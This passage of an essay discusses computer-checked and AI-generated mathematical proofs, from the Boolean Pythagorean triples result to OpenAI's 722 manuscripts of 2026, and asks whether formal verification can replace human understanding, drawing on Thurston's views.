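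A reader who has done this can be certain that the theorem is true, as long as the checking program is sound and the 19 lines of code that write out the problem are correct. The reader still has little idea why it is true. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

They did find part of a reason. If 2,520 is red, then in every successful colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. But

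5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825²

625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can check these sums with a calculator, and they show what goes wrong at 7,825. They don't show why those four numbers must have those colours, which Heule and colleagues also established by computer.

Certainty is valuable even without an explanation. Before this proof, nobody knew whether such a limit existed, and mathematicians can now use the result in other work. Thurston himself accepted that people sometimes want a validated result that they can quote and rely on without needing to learn it.

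Some truths may also have no short explanation. Heule and colleagues ask whether people could ever read a proof of their theorem, or whether an enormous list of cases is the best possible proof. They think it conceivable that a similar limit exists for every number of colours, but that the proofs grow so quickly that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove the general statement. If their own theorem has no shorter proof, a better teacher couldn't add anything for a reader who has checked the file. But nobody has shown that no shorter proof exists, and failing to find one is weak evidence.

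### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That is about as long as the "few hours" Thurston gives for reading one short paper.

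Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Four days after the release, they added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Corrections began almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica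 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The theorem takes nine lines to state in Lean and uses a standard definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly see what the computer has checked. Leech and colleagues list an independent replication of the check and a follow-up paper. They also quote the number theorist Calegari, who called the result "a very strong intermediate result" two days after the release. The 199-page paper was easier to read because people had edited it.

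*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, has announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. If that proof is right, nobody will need the 7/8 theorem for the facts about zeros, and its method may matter more than its result.

Specialists found many of the other manuscripts hard to read. In an article that Superinteressante reprinted as *Matematicalipse*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other authors better.

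OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, and an account by Henry Yuen suggests that the summaries may not help readers much. Few readers could have been better prepared than Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing who in 2016 had proved a weaker version of a theorem that OpenAI's model proved in August 2026. The theorem concerns how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct because it has a Lean version. He could see that it started where his own paper had stopped, but he expected to need some time to digest it. He found the document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

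The style of machine-written proofs may be part of the problem. Studies cited in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that such proofs are verbose, keep returning to local details and rely more on procedure and algebra than on structural insight. Thurston wrote that when he read a paper in a field he knew, he looked for the thoughts between the lines, and that once he had the idea, he usually didn't need the formal details.

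Early in his career, he proved major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, faster than he could write them up. He published the most important in what he called a conventional, formidable style. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians began to leave the field. He thought this was because his proofs were hard to learn and left little credit for anyone else. In his next field, he concentrated on teaching people his ways of thinking, and the field thrived.

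Machine-written mathematics can spread quickly too. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques had solved other important problems within days, and that mathematicians had substantially improved the result within weeks. Many mathematicians already knew the algebraic number theory used in the proof, although nobody had successfully applied it to this problem, and they had only one proof to absorb instead of hundreds.

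### Faster checking, slow reading

Computers are quickly getting better at checking proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September 2026 to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. By November, they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no one person had fully understood. Axiom Math reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

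Thurston recalled that when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, experts soon believed the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. A machine-written proof may pass a detailed check before anyone understands its ideas.

A computer can verify a proof that differs from the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution in Lean. OpenAI published it on 8 September. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anyone who had studied the 166-page paper to learn why the verified proof works would therefore have been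 reading about a different proof. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

OpenAI has not yet released another proof, a 1,147-page work on Yang–Mills theory in physics. The five physicists deciding what to do with it first want to be convinced that it is correct, so the release has to wait until readers have checked it.

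*What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches the October manuscripts for ideas that mathematicians could reuse. It covers 38 of the 372 groups and lists the steps in each that need closer examination. If each of the 722 manuscripts had only 20 pages, the text files would contain about 230 million bits and arrive in less than a second over an ordinary wireless link. A specialist who spent three hours on each manuscript would need 2,166 hours to read them all, or about a working year. But no one specializes in all these areas, and Thurston wrote that even the everyday concepts of one subfield are often foreign to mathematicians in another.
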